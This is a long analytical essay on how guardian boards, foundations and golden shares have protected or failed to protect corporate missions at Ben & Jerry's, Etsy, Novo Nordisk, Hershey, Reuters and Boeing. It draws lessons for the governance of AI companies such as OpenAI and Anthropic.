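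More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of the stock. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement. Fried and Reiter count this loss as a cost of the dispute, but Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and press coverage blamed rising commodity prices. Nobody has separated the effect of the dispute from that of the results. If the dispute caused even a thirtieth of the fall, that loss would about equal what Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's.

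Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the permanent right to run the business in Israel and the territories, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. He did not get the English trademarks. The independent board sued Unilever on 5 July, after the transfer had closed.

The board and Unilever settled in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent, which Unilever could not unreasonably refuse. Unilever also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, and a later amendment set this support at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

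The settlement soon led to another dispute. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. Unilever then rejected her next choices. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding the promised money and blocking statements about Gaza. The board later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the foundation, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

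### New rules for directors

Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, so it still bears about a fifth of any loss. Fried and Reiter are therefore nearly right that the demerger permanently shields Unilever's investors from the guardians.

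As the demerger went through, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. Independent directors could now serve only nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Every director also had to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing, which left only the two directors the owner had appointed. Magnum says that the directors became ineligible and that it did not remove them. The distinction matters legally because the 2000 agreement left removal to the Class I directors themselves.

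On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that, as he read the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the foundation can sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments continue.

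Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper and said Magnum was undermining the mission's independence. A company spokesperson said the appointments were about having "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

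Magnum went further in September and accused Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), the company alleges that she put friends on the board and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the filing part of a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. No court had tested the allegations when Magnum made them. If the claims about friends and money are true, they would point to a weakness in any board that picks its own members, since the people best placed to discipline the chair may owe their seats to her.

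### Too much power or too little

Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may do too much as well as too little, because they lack the incentives that investors can give directors. Investors can replace directors who waste their money and can pay the others in stock. Nobody can design a similar reward for benefiting humanity or ending injustice, because nobody can measure either well enough. Fried and Reiter call guardians who also choose their own successors "agents without principals".

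They call harming investors and the mission at once "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". They argue that the directors of Ben & Jerry's hurt Unilever and got the opposite of what they wanted. Zinger, who had needed the company's consent to renew his license, no longer needs anyone's consent.

By their count, only three companies have ever combined outside investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two have each had a public crisis. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but does not say for whom.

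A competing explanation is that the Ben & Jerry's board failed because Unilever could bypass it. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that a subsidiary with a social mission is fatally vulnerable if its parent company has other motives and no one to check it. It proposes imposing duties on the parent similar to directors' fiduciary duties.

Imagining a stronger board is one way to choose between these readings. Suppose the 2000 agreement had barred Unilever from transferring any rights to the brand without the directors' consent. Zinger's license would have expired at the end of 2022, and he would have had to stop selling Ben & Jerry's unless his lawsuit or an Israeli authority had forced a renewal. The directors would have got what they wanted, but Unilever's investors would have suffered at least as much as they did, because the states would have had a real boycott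 to punish.

At Ben & Jerry's, the two parts of double trouble, harm to investors and harm to the mission, had different causes. Investors suffered because the directors answered to nobody, as Fried and Reiter say. The mission suffered mostly because the directors had too little power to finish what they started. Their lack of accountability may explain why they tried, but the attempt backfired because Unilever controlled the assets.

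The directors also made mistakes that more power would not have excused. They gave Unilever, a hostile owner, 17 months' notice, and it needed only 11. They had no agreement on what would replace the license. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors misjudged the limits of their power, or that taking a stand mattered more to them than succeeding. Directors who expected to lose their seats if they failed would probably have checked first how Unilever could respond.

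Another dispute is whether the decision fell within the board's remit. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not, because the company's historical mission concerned issues like sustainability and philanthropy, and its articles call the mission "nonpartisan". But the same clause, which they quote in a footnote, includes eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and the merger agreement allowed the objectives to evolve. Neither side had needed to settle what the wording meant in the previous 20 years, so a board could honestly read it as covering the West Bank and an owner could be sincerely astonished by that reading.

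Fried and Reiter's remedy, a supermajority override like Anthropic's, would have protected Unilever but left Ben & Jerry's without an independent guardian. Because Unilever owned all the shares, under this rule it could have dismissed the board at any time, including in 2008, when the directors objected to closing the Waterbury factory. An override leaves guardians some independence only if the votes are spread among owners who would struggle to agree.

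### How far ice cream bears on a safety veto

Ben & Jerry's is only one case, and it became an example because it went wrong in public. A guardian that quietly wins an argument over a factory gets little attention. The company's twenty years of relative peace should count for something, but it had few disagreements comparable to the costly ones about safety that an AI company may face every few months.

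The legal positions also differ. The Ben & Jerry's board sat beneath an owner that appointed the chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company it guards, and Anthropic's trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so neither has a parent company that can sell part of the business without its knowledge. In this respect, the Ben & Jerry's case probably understates the power of guardians at AI companies.

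A safety veto is also easier to carry out than the decision on the license. If a committee refuses to release a model, it stays unreleased without further action, whereas the ice-cream directors were trying to end an existing business that Zinger ran in another country. A veto would be just as hard to enforce if a partner already had its own right to sell the model, because the partner could sell it anyway, as Zinger did with the ice cream.

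Safety decisions sometimes rest on better evidence than a judgment about whether selling ice cream in a settlement contradicts a company's values, which no test could settle. A test can show that a model helps people attack computer networks, and engineers who dislike the result can repeat the test. But the decision to delay a release also depends on how much risk is acceptable and what competitors will do, and "benefits all of humanity" gives a director no more guidance on those questions than the Ben & Jerry's mission did.

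An AI company can learn more from the legal details of this dispute than from its politics. Magnum removed the board's independent members by rewriting the eligibility rules, and the directors then learned that they could not sue on the company's behalf. A guardian's strength therefore depends partly on who can set term limits or impose a code of conduct, and on who can go to court. OpenAI has partly addressed the risk of rewritten rules by giving the Foundation a veto over harmful bylaw changes. Funding is harder to protect, since Unilever agreed in writing to pay and the former directors are still suing over missed payments.

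### Etsy in 2017

Etsy, founded in Brooklyn in 2005, became a certified B Corporation in 2012. The certification comes from B Lab, a nonprofit that scores how companies treat their workers, communities and the environment. It is a private label and gives B Lab no vote in the company. It is easily confused with the public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a legal form. But B Lab requires certified companies to adopt a benefit form where the law offers one, and Etsy had until the end of 2017 to become a Delaware PBC.

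Etsy sold shares to the public in April 2015 at $16 each. By the spring of 2017 they traded at about $11, and investors complained that the company spent too much on overheads. The hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of the stock, made its criticisms public on 2 May. It wanted lower costs and a review of the company's options, including a sale. The same day, Etsy reported a quarterly loss, announced 80 job cuts and replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its directors, Josh Silverman.

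The investment firms TPG and Dragoneer disclosed stakes later that month. In June Etsy cut about 140 more jobs, bringing the two-month total to more than a fifth of its staff. Silverman also disbanded the team in charge of social and environmental work. In November he said Etsy would not become a PBC, and the certification lapsed.

A fund with 2% of the votes can't elect a director by itself. It had influence because the other shareholders had lost money and might have supported it, and because a buyer might have emerged. B Lab could only withdraw its label, which didn't threaten the board because it had already decided to give the label up.

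Investor pressure may not have been the main reason for the change in management. Etsy was losing money, and an ordinary board might well have replaced Dickerson without a letter from a hedge fund. The company could also have cut its overheads and still kept its certification. Converting to a public benefit corporation would have required approval from holders of two-thirds of the stock, at a time when few listed companies had tried it. New managers under pressure had little reason to spend months asking investors to approve a structure that gave investors' interests less weight.

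Etsy's share price roughly doubled by the end of the year. In 2018 the company raised the commission it charges sellers from 3.5% to 5%, but in 2019 it began offsetting the carbon emissions from shipping. Etsy kept the parts of its mission that its managers thought compatible with growth, and no one outside management had the power to insist on the rest.

### A takeover in numbers

Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift explains how a company can lose its social mission even when most of its shareholders approve of that mission. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises the theory, shareholders act on their conscience only as far as they feel responsible for the result. In a large listed company, each shareholder owns too few shares to feel responsible for a takeover.

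Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders, each holding one share worth $100, and runs an expensive social programme. A bidder could raise the value of each share to $115 by ending the programme, and offers $110 a share. It needs 501 shares. If it gets them, it will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $105. If it doesn't, it will return the shares and drop the bid. Nine hundred of the shareholders would each give up $25 to keep the programme.

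Taken together, those 900 should refuse. A share worth $100 plus a programme worth $25 to its owner beats $110 in cash. But each of them decides alone, and the choice looks different to one shareholder:

| Number of other shareholders who sell | If she sells | If she refuses | Better choice for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 or more | $110, and the programme ends | $105, and the programme ends | Selling, by $5 |
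| Exactly 500 | $110, and the programme ends | $100, and the programme survives | Refusing, by $15 |
| 499 or fewer | She gets her share back, and the programme survives | She keeps her share, and the programme survives | No difference |

Refusing helps her only if exactly 500 others sell. If she puts the chance of that at one in 1,000, selling costs her an average of 1.5 cents. If she thinks there is even a 10% chance that the bid will succeed without her, selling gains her an average of 50 cents. So she sells, and the other 899 reason the same way. The bidder gets every share, and each of the 900 ends up $15 worse off, by her own valuation, than if they had all refused.

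A vote by the 1,000 shareholders on whether to sell the company at $110 would have gone differently. Each would have received the same price whichever way she voted. With no $5 penalty for refusing, the 900 could have voted for what they wanted.

The example depends on the bidder's power to force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price. If they could keep shares worth $115 after the takeover, they would make more by refusing than by selling, and the bid might fail because they wanted more money, not because they objected to the takeover. The example also assumes that nobody refuses on principle. If 500 shareholders would rather lose $5 than take part, the bidder cannot get the 501 it needs.

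Most companies never receive a bid. In the theory, directors who want to stay in charge see the danger and end the programme themselves. The shares then rise towards $115, which leaves a bidder nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe, wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximise profit, so the drift can continue even without a bidder. Etsy resembles this kind of drift more than a takeover, because its own board made the cuts and no buyer appeared.

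### Where a guardian or a benefit charter would intervene

If a guardian has the right to elect most directors, buying shares no longer gives a bidder the power to change policy. In the example, the bidder could buy all 1,000 shares and still be unable to end the programme. The company would be worth only $100 a share to the bidder, who would therefore have no reason to make the tempting $110 offer. Hart and Zingales list similar remedies for a founder who wants to keep a company "clean": extra votes for some shares, a board like that of a charitable foundation, or a charter clause committing the company to its policy.

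A benefit charter matters later, when the board responds to the offer or to the fear of one. It corrects the mistaken belief about the law and gives directors who want to keep the programme a defence if someone sues. But each shareholder still has the same reason to sell. A bidder with a majority of the votes can elect new directors, who can balance the interests differently or ask the bidder to vote to end the company's benefit status.

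PBC status would probably have changed little at Etsy, because the law had not forced the directors to dismiss Dickerson or give up the certification. A charter permitting them to do otherwise would mainly have stopped them from using the law as an excuse. A guardian that elected most of the board could have kept the certification and ignored the hedge fund, but it would still have had to address the losses.

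## Novo Nordisk, Hershey and Reuters: owners charged with a purpose

Industrial foundations, which no bidder can buy out, control many of Denmark's largest companies. These foundations govern themselves and usually received their controlling shares from the company's founder. One has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations and 70% of the value of its stock market. They are old and numerous enough for economists to study statistically, which isn't possible with OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of this research measures profits and survival, so it is better evidence on whether a company can prosper under such an owner than on whether the owner protects anyone besides the company.

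### How a foundation controls a company

The founder writes the foundation's charter, chooses its first directors and can never take the shares back. In most foundations the directors then elect their own successors. Hansmann and Thomsen consider the charter of the Hempel Foundation typical. The foundation's first aim is to continue and develop the Hempel companies. Once the directors have met that aim, they give profits to cultural, scientific and humanitarian causes.

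*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) explains that a foundation's directors owe their fiduciary duty to the foundation and the goals in its charter. They elect the company's board, as any majority shareholder would, and usually expect to approve its strategy and its choice of chief executive. They earn a fixed fee and get no stock options. Their average age is 64, so few are likely to be trying to impress a future employer.

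If the company needs money from investors, it can sell them shares with one vote each while the foundation keeps shares with several votes each. Danish companies used to do this often, but Thomsen notes that institutional investors have refused to buy into new arrangements like this in recent decades.

A government agency, the Foundation Authority, supervises the foundations. It checks that they obey the law and their charters, and it can demand information or send in an outside auditor. The directors need its approval to change the charter or make an extraordinary decision that might endanger the foundation's purpose. The agency can replace a foundation's board for gross violations, but it rarely does, and low profits don't count as a violation. It can't overrule ordinary business decisions, and private parties generally can't sue the directors for mismanagement.

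This leaves the directors about as free as the self-appointed guardians whom Fried and Reiter criticise. But a Danish foundation's mission seldom conflicts sharply with profit, because its charter usually requires it to keep the company prosperous. The Danish record is therefore evidence about one part of Fried and Reiter's objection, the concern that guardians who lose no money by failing will run a company badly.

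### Caution, profits and growth

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 other limited companies, using data from 2003 to 2012. It left out financial firms and companies with assets of less than a million kroner (about €130,000).

The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt. Their owners' capital covered 52% of their assets on average, against 42% at other companies, so they had less to repay in a bad year. The gap was 11 percentage points after adjusting for size, profitability and industry, though it shrank to six in a comparison with family-owned companies. Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often than comparable companies, but this difference disappeared after a year of losses.

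The evidence that foundation-owned companies plan further ahead is weaker. They scored 0.48 on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, while other companies scored 0.46. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower than the others on the part of the index that covers investment, although the data on research spending were patchy.

Most studies find little difference in profits between foundation-owned companies and others. Thomsen reviews several, including one of the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992, in which foundation-owned companies earned about the same returns as companies with other owners. A later study covered all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012. The large ones earned more on their assets than other large companies, and the small ones earned less than other small companies. *Foundation Owned Firms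 in Germany* compares German foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and finds that they finance themselves more cautiously but perform somewhat worse financially.

Foundation ownership seems to go with slower growth. In the 2000–2012 study, foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year and others by 6.7%. After 12 years at those rates, a foundation-owned company would be 76% larger and another company 118% larger. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid mergers that would dilute their control and are reluctant to borrow for acquisitions. A brewery can survive slower growth, but an AI lab that grew so much more slowly than its competitors might soon have no advanced models to apply its safety policies to.

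Caution can also be profitable. Thomsen describes a study of Norwegian savings banks that had no owners. Between 1985 and 2002 they earned 0.88% a year on their assets, while ordinary commercial banks earned 0.32%. The difference mattered most during the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992, when the savings banks' conservative finances protected them. But an AI lab can't count on the same reward, because delaying a dangerous model mostly protects outsiders, while avoiding bad loans protects the bank itself.

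Hansmann and Thomsen also compared 110 foundation-owned companies with one another. They scored each foundation on features that should lead its directors to judge the company as a founder would, with some distance from its managers. Companies whose foundations scored higher were more profitable. Thomsen's review gives one example of such distance, a foundation board that shares no members with the company's board. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's ten directors seem to also sit on the company's board. The Danish result suggests that this overlap may hurt profitability as well as independence, but the study didn't measure how overlap affects a safety mission.

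### The trouble with judging from survivors

Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of company. The 2018 study found a less dramatic difference, with foundation-owned companies having a 30% chance of surviving beyond age 40, compared with 10% for other companies.

Much of that gap could arise even if foundations did nothing for their companies. A founder usually hands a company to a foundation late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so the company has already survived for decades.

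Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year and 200 are still in business 30 years later. Twenty of their founders now give their companies to foundations. Over the next ten years, half of the 200 fail, at the same rate whoever owns them. That leaves 10 of the 20 foundation-owned companies in business (50%) and 90 of the other 980 (9%). The foundation-owned companies look more than five times as likely to reach the age of 40, even though foundation ownership made no difference.

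Thomsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting at age 30. Of the companies that reached 30 without a foundation, 80% had disappeared by 60, compared with 30% of those that had one, so the late start doesn't fully explain the difference.

Other selection effects remain. Founders presumably choose a foundation for a company they expect to last. The foundation-owned companies were also much bigger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38, and large companies fail less often. The study also counts a company as gone when another company absorbs it, so an investor who sells a thriving business adds to the apparent failure rate, while a foundation that refuses every offer does not. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that long-term thinking may partly lead to foundation ownership as well as result from it.

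The comparison of profits has a similar problem. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that foreign groups often buy the most profitable Danish companies that have no foundation. Those companies then leave the Danish stock exchange and the comparison, which makes foundation-owned companies look better. On the other hand, the foundation-owned companies in their sample had belonged to foundations for about four decades on average, and Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that early success could affect profits for so long. An older study by Thomsen did find that the relative performance of foundation-owned companies declined with age, as one would expect if the effect of early success was partly fading.

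The most useful test follows the same companies before and after a change of owner. Thomsen reviews a study in which he and Johan Kuhn compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar ones that did not. The switch had no significant effect on performance. So foundation ownership probably doesn't make a company much more profitable, but it doesn't ruin the company either.

Industrial foundations have an interest in this research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added a missing acknowledgement that nine of them, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the project. Independent researchers should repeat the work, though the funding is no reason to dismiss results based on official registers and company accounts.

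### Novo Nordisk's two classes of share

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, each of its A shares carries ten votes and each B share carries one. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through its holding company, Novo Holdings. The A shares make up 24% of the share capital but carry 76% of the votes. The foundation also has B shares, which bring its total to 28.1% of the capital and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings.

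Someone who bought every share the Novo Nordisk Foundation doesn't own would have almost 72% of Novo Nordisk but less than 23% of the votes. A very high price wouldn't persuade the foundation to give up control, because its articles forbid it to sell the A shares and, as it explains on its website, oblige it to keep a controlling interest.

The foundation can't amend the company's articles alone. According to the *Corporate governance* chapter of Novo Nordisk's annual report, an amendment needs two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented, and the foundation has far too little capital for that. But a simple majority of votes is enough for most other resolutions. This is almost the reverse of a supermajority override like Anthropic's, because the other shareholders can't remove the foundation's rights without its consent, however many of them agree.

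### The purge of 2025

Novo Nordisk pioneered the new weight-loss drugs and was briefly Europe's most valuable company. It then lost ground in the United States to Eli Lilly and to sellers of copycat drugs. By October 2025 its shares had fallen 56% in a year. The company had already replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar, who took over in August and planned to cut 11% of the workforce.

The company's board then wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep most of its existing members, while the foundation wanted a far more extensive change. In an announcement by Novo Nordisk (2025) on 21 October, the chair, Helge Lund, said the two sides had failed to agree and that the board had called a shareholders' meeting after considering the foundation's position and its "control of the majority of votes".

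Seven directors, including Lund, stepped down at the meeting on 14 November, and shareholders elected four new ones. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, also became chair of the company, where he had been chief executive from 2000 to 2016. Four directors elected by employees kept their seats, as did the head of Novo Holdings.

The foundation gave commercial reasons for all this. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said Sørensen would support the new managers in "regaining the company's growth momentum" and find a long-term successor as chair. According to Novo Nordisk, he told the shareholders' meeting that he would attend to the interests of all shareholders, not only the foundation's. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) reports that he blamed the old board for reacting too slowly to changes in the American market and called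 this "a huge failure". He didn't accuse the board of neglecting patients or putting profit before the foundation's purpose.

A defender could answer that commercial performance is part of the purpose. The foundation has a duty to keep control of Novo Nordisk, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* says the level of its grants depends partly on its holding company's results. A weaker Novo Nordisk would eventually mean less money for science and humanitarian work. This is a fair reading of an industrial foundation's purpose. On that reading, profit and purpose were aligned in 2025, so the episode doesn't show what the foundation would do if a profitable drug turned out to harm patients.

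The episode is better evidence that a guardian can use its power successfully. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but agreed to reinstate him within five days. Novo Nordisk's foundation got what it wanted in less than a month, with several advantages. The foundation's chair had run the company for 16 years. The foundation supported the sitting chief executive instead of removing him, and it said publicly what the old directors had done wrong. A rival also could not have hired Novo Nordisk's 78,500 employees over a weekend, and the company would have kept its patents and factories even if many of them had left.

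Other shareholders had little influence on the outcome. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6% of the company at the end of 2025, abstained in the November vote on Sørensen. In March 2026 it said it would also abstain on his re-election because of concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Sørensen plans to lead both boards for only two or three years. While he does, the foundation gives up some of the distance from the company that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with better results.

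### The American limit on foundation ownership

An American founder would struggle to copy this structure. Since 1969, federal tax law has limited a private foundation, together with people connected to it, to 20% of a company's voting stock. The government taxes holdings above the limit at 10% of their value, then at 200% if the foundation doesn't sell them in time. A foundation that owned all of a $1 billion company would be $800 million over the limit, so it would owe $80 million at first and another $1.6 billion if it didn't sell in time.

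Congress feared that foundation managers would neglect their charitable work to run a business. It also thought that companies with charitable owners might compete unfairly with companies whose owners paid tax. Thomsen cites a critic of the law, Joel Fleishman, who replied that other rules already dealt with unfair subsidies and that a large foundation could set up separate offices for its business and its grants. In 2018 Congress added an exception for a foundation that owns all of a company and receives all its profits for charity, but the exception doesn't help a company that needs outside investors.

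The limit applies to private foundations. Public charities, which include universities, hospitals and organisations with broad public support, can own more. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed, which would probably have exceeded the limit for a private foundation. Anthropic's trust is less exposed to a tax on share value because its Class T share has no claim on profits.

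### Hershey: a guardian ready to sell

The Hershey Company is a rare survivor from before the 1969 law. Its founder, Milton Hershey, left most of his fortune to a trust for a boarding school in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The school first served orphans and now takes children from poor families. Hansmann and Thomsen note that the trust has held a majority of the company's votes for nearly a century. In 2002 it had about 77% of the votes and a little under a third of the shares. Those shares made up more than half of the trust's assets.

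In July 2002 news came out that the trustees planned to sell the company. Their reason was respectable, because trustees should normally spread their investments and a collapse in one company's shares could have cost the school much of its income. Hershey's share price rose by about a quarter as investors anticipated a takeover.

Employees, residents and former pupils campaigned against the sale because they feared a buyer would close local factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a county court to intervene. On 4 September a judge temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion that month, but the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject it and end the sale process. The state then passed a law that requires trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before they give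 up control, and to consider the effect on the community.

The trust existed to run a school, and the company was an investment for that purpose, so the trustees had not obviously betrayed their duty. People who wanted to save the factories thought Milton Hershey had meant to protect the town as well. Because the trustees read their duties differently, these people had to rely on a public official. Novo Nordisk's foundation doesn't face this choice because its articles forbid a sale.

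OpenAI has separated the decision to sell stock from the decision to give up control, which Hershey's trustees had to make together. The Foundation could sell part of its economic stake to pay for grants and still appoint the company's directors through its Class N shares. The Foundation's directors could argue, as Hershey's trustees did, that holding so much wealth in one company is imprudent, but that would justify selling only the ordinary stock, without giving up control.

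In a later event study, Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick examined what the reversal cost by comparing Hershey's share price changes around the news with the changes they would have expected from the market as a whole. By that measure, the shares gained when the sale was planned and lost most of the gain when it collapsed. Sitkoff and Klick treat this as evidence that the trust's control made the company less efficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one incident at one company, and point out that Hershey's shares did much better than both its industry and the Dow Jones average over the four years around it.

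Both findings can be true, because a company may do well under its old owner and still be worth more to a competitor that could combine the brands and close factories. When the sale failed, shareholders lost that extra value, but the town kept jobs whose value to it isn't reflected in the share price.

### Reuters: a veto over ownership

The trust that protected the news agency Reuters had a much narrower task. The newspapers that owned Reuters set it up in 1941 to keep the agency's news independent and free from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave the trustees a golden share, a share with little or no economic value that can block or outvote all others on stated matters.

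This Founders Share usually had no effect, and it didn't let the trustees elect the board or run the company. Reuters' rules barred any shareholder from owning 15% or more of the company. If someone tried to gain control of 30% of the votes, or if shareholders tried to alter the Founders Share's rights, the trustees could cast enough votes to prevail. For example, if a media owner with 40% of the votes had persuaded holders of another 35% to strip the share of its powers, the trustees could have used their single share to outvote them.

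In 2007 the Canadian information company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the merged group, more than three times the limit. The trustees had the power to stop this but waived the limit for Woodbridge, which promised to support the trust's principles. The merger was completed in April 2008.

By granting the waiver, the trustees gave up the principle that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest. They kept the principles on integrity and freedom from bias, which now applied to the whole merged group, and they kept the Founders Share as a defence against any other buyer. They evidently thought that control by one family publicly committed to independent news was an acceptable risk, and that Reuters would be stronger as part of a larger company. That may have been wise, since a guardian that never compromises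 could leave its company too weak to carry out the mission. But if the family's attitude changes, the trustees can no longer rely on scattered ownership to restrain it.

The golden share also did little to protect the newsroom's budget, which can affect the quality of news as much as ownership does. A contract protected it better. When Thomson Reuters sold a majority of its financial data business in 2018, the business agreed to pay Reuters News at least $325 million a year for 30 years.

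Still, a narrow veto is easier to apply, and investors know what they are accepting. Anyone can check whether a shareholder owns 15% of a company, so the trustees needed no technical staff to know when to act. A golden share for AI safety would need an equally plain trigger, such as the release of a model without a report from an outside tester. A veto over "unsafe" models would bring back disputes about whether the evidence shows a model is unsafe. Anthropic's Class T share instead carries the right to elect directors, who can deal with any safety question but may decide to do nothing.

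### What differs at a fast-growing AI company

The conditions that helped these three guardians are mostly missing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Novo Nordisk | Hershey | Reuters | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for outside capital | Modest, because drug sales pay for much of its growth | Modest | Modest, though it merged to become larger | Very large |
| The guardian's purpose | Keep control of a successful company and fund grants | Support a school | Keep news independent | Develop AI that is safe and benefits humanity |
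| What stays if staff leave | Patents and factories | Brands and factories | Customers, data and archives | Models that soon become outdated, and computing contracts |
| Outside supervision | Danish Foundation Authority | Pennsylvania's attorney general and courts | No comparable official | Two attorneys general for OpenAI, but no comparable official for Anthropic's trust |

Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies with enough equity and cash flow to fund much of their own expansion. For an AI company, needing investors' money is a bigger difficulty than keeping a majority of votes. If a guardian's shares carry ten votes each and other shares carry one, the guardian keeps its majority until its shares fall below one-eleventh of the capital, and investors in Anthropic's listing accepted even less influence than that. But a company that expects to need more money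 soon has to care what investors think, however few votes they have. Novo Nordisk's foundation could ignore the Norwegian fund's abstention because the company didn't depend on selling new shares to it.

The guardians' purposes differ even more. Danish foundation directors can usually serve the charter by helping the company make money. The two goals conflict only occasionally, for example when a profitable merger would dilute the foundation's control. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust exist largely for cases in which the most profitable decision might be the wrong one. Decades of good Danish results therefore provide little evidence about how guardians would handle those cases.

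If many of its staff left at once, an AI company would still own the models they had trained and could keep selling them for a while, as Novo Nordisk could keep selling Wegovy. But a drug patent lasts for years, while a competitor may overtake a model within months. The guardian would have to rebuild the research team in that time, or the company would lose the influence that was the reason for guarding it.

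Outside supervision is the advantage that OpenAI comes closest to matching. Hershey's experience shows that an attorney general with a court order can stop a guardian from giving up control, but may be acting for voters who live near the factory. OpenAI's supervisors answer to voters in California and Delaware, while most of the people an AI accident could harm live elsewhere.

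## Boeing and the nuclear industry: safety through ordinary governance

Boeing and the companies that run America's nuclear power plants rely on ordinary governance to protect safety, with no foundation or trust above them. A federal agency supervises each industry. Plane crashes and reactor shutdowns are easy to count, so these arrangements are easier to judge than an AI company's. Two of Boeing's new planes crashed within five months, and the company had another serious failure after reforming its board. Nuclear plants, by contrast, became much more reliable in the decades after their operators began to inspect one another.

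### Boeing before the crashes

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to Airbus, whose updated A320 burned less fuel. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

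Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the new model without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. Southwest first ordered 150 planes, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. This gave managers a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

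Some Boeing employees had seen the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design and assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant near Seattle that builds the 737, warned the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged him to halt production. Production continued, and Pierson wrote to the board in February 2019, weeks before the second crash. Investigators mainly blamed MCAS for the crashes rather than the factory problems he described, but his experience shows that even a senior employee could do little more than warn the people above him.

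The directors had no regular way to learn about such concerns. According to the stockholders who later sued them, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on finance. Managers reported to the board mostly on production and cost. The board held its first call about the Lion Air crash nearly four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

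### The duty of oversight

The stockholders claimed that Boeing's directors had breached the duty of oversight, which requires directors of Delaware companies to try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks. Directors can breach it by never trying to set up a system for reporting those risks to the board, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

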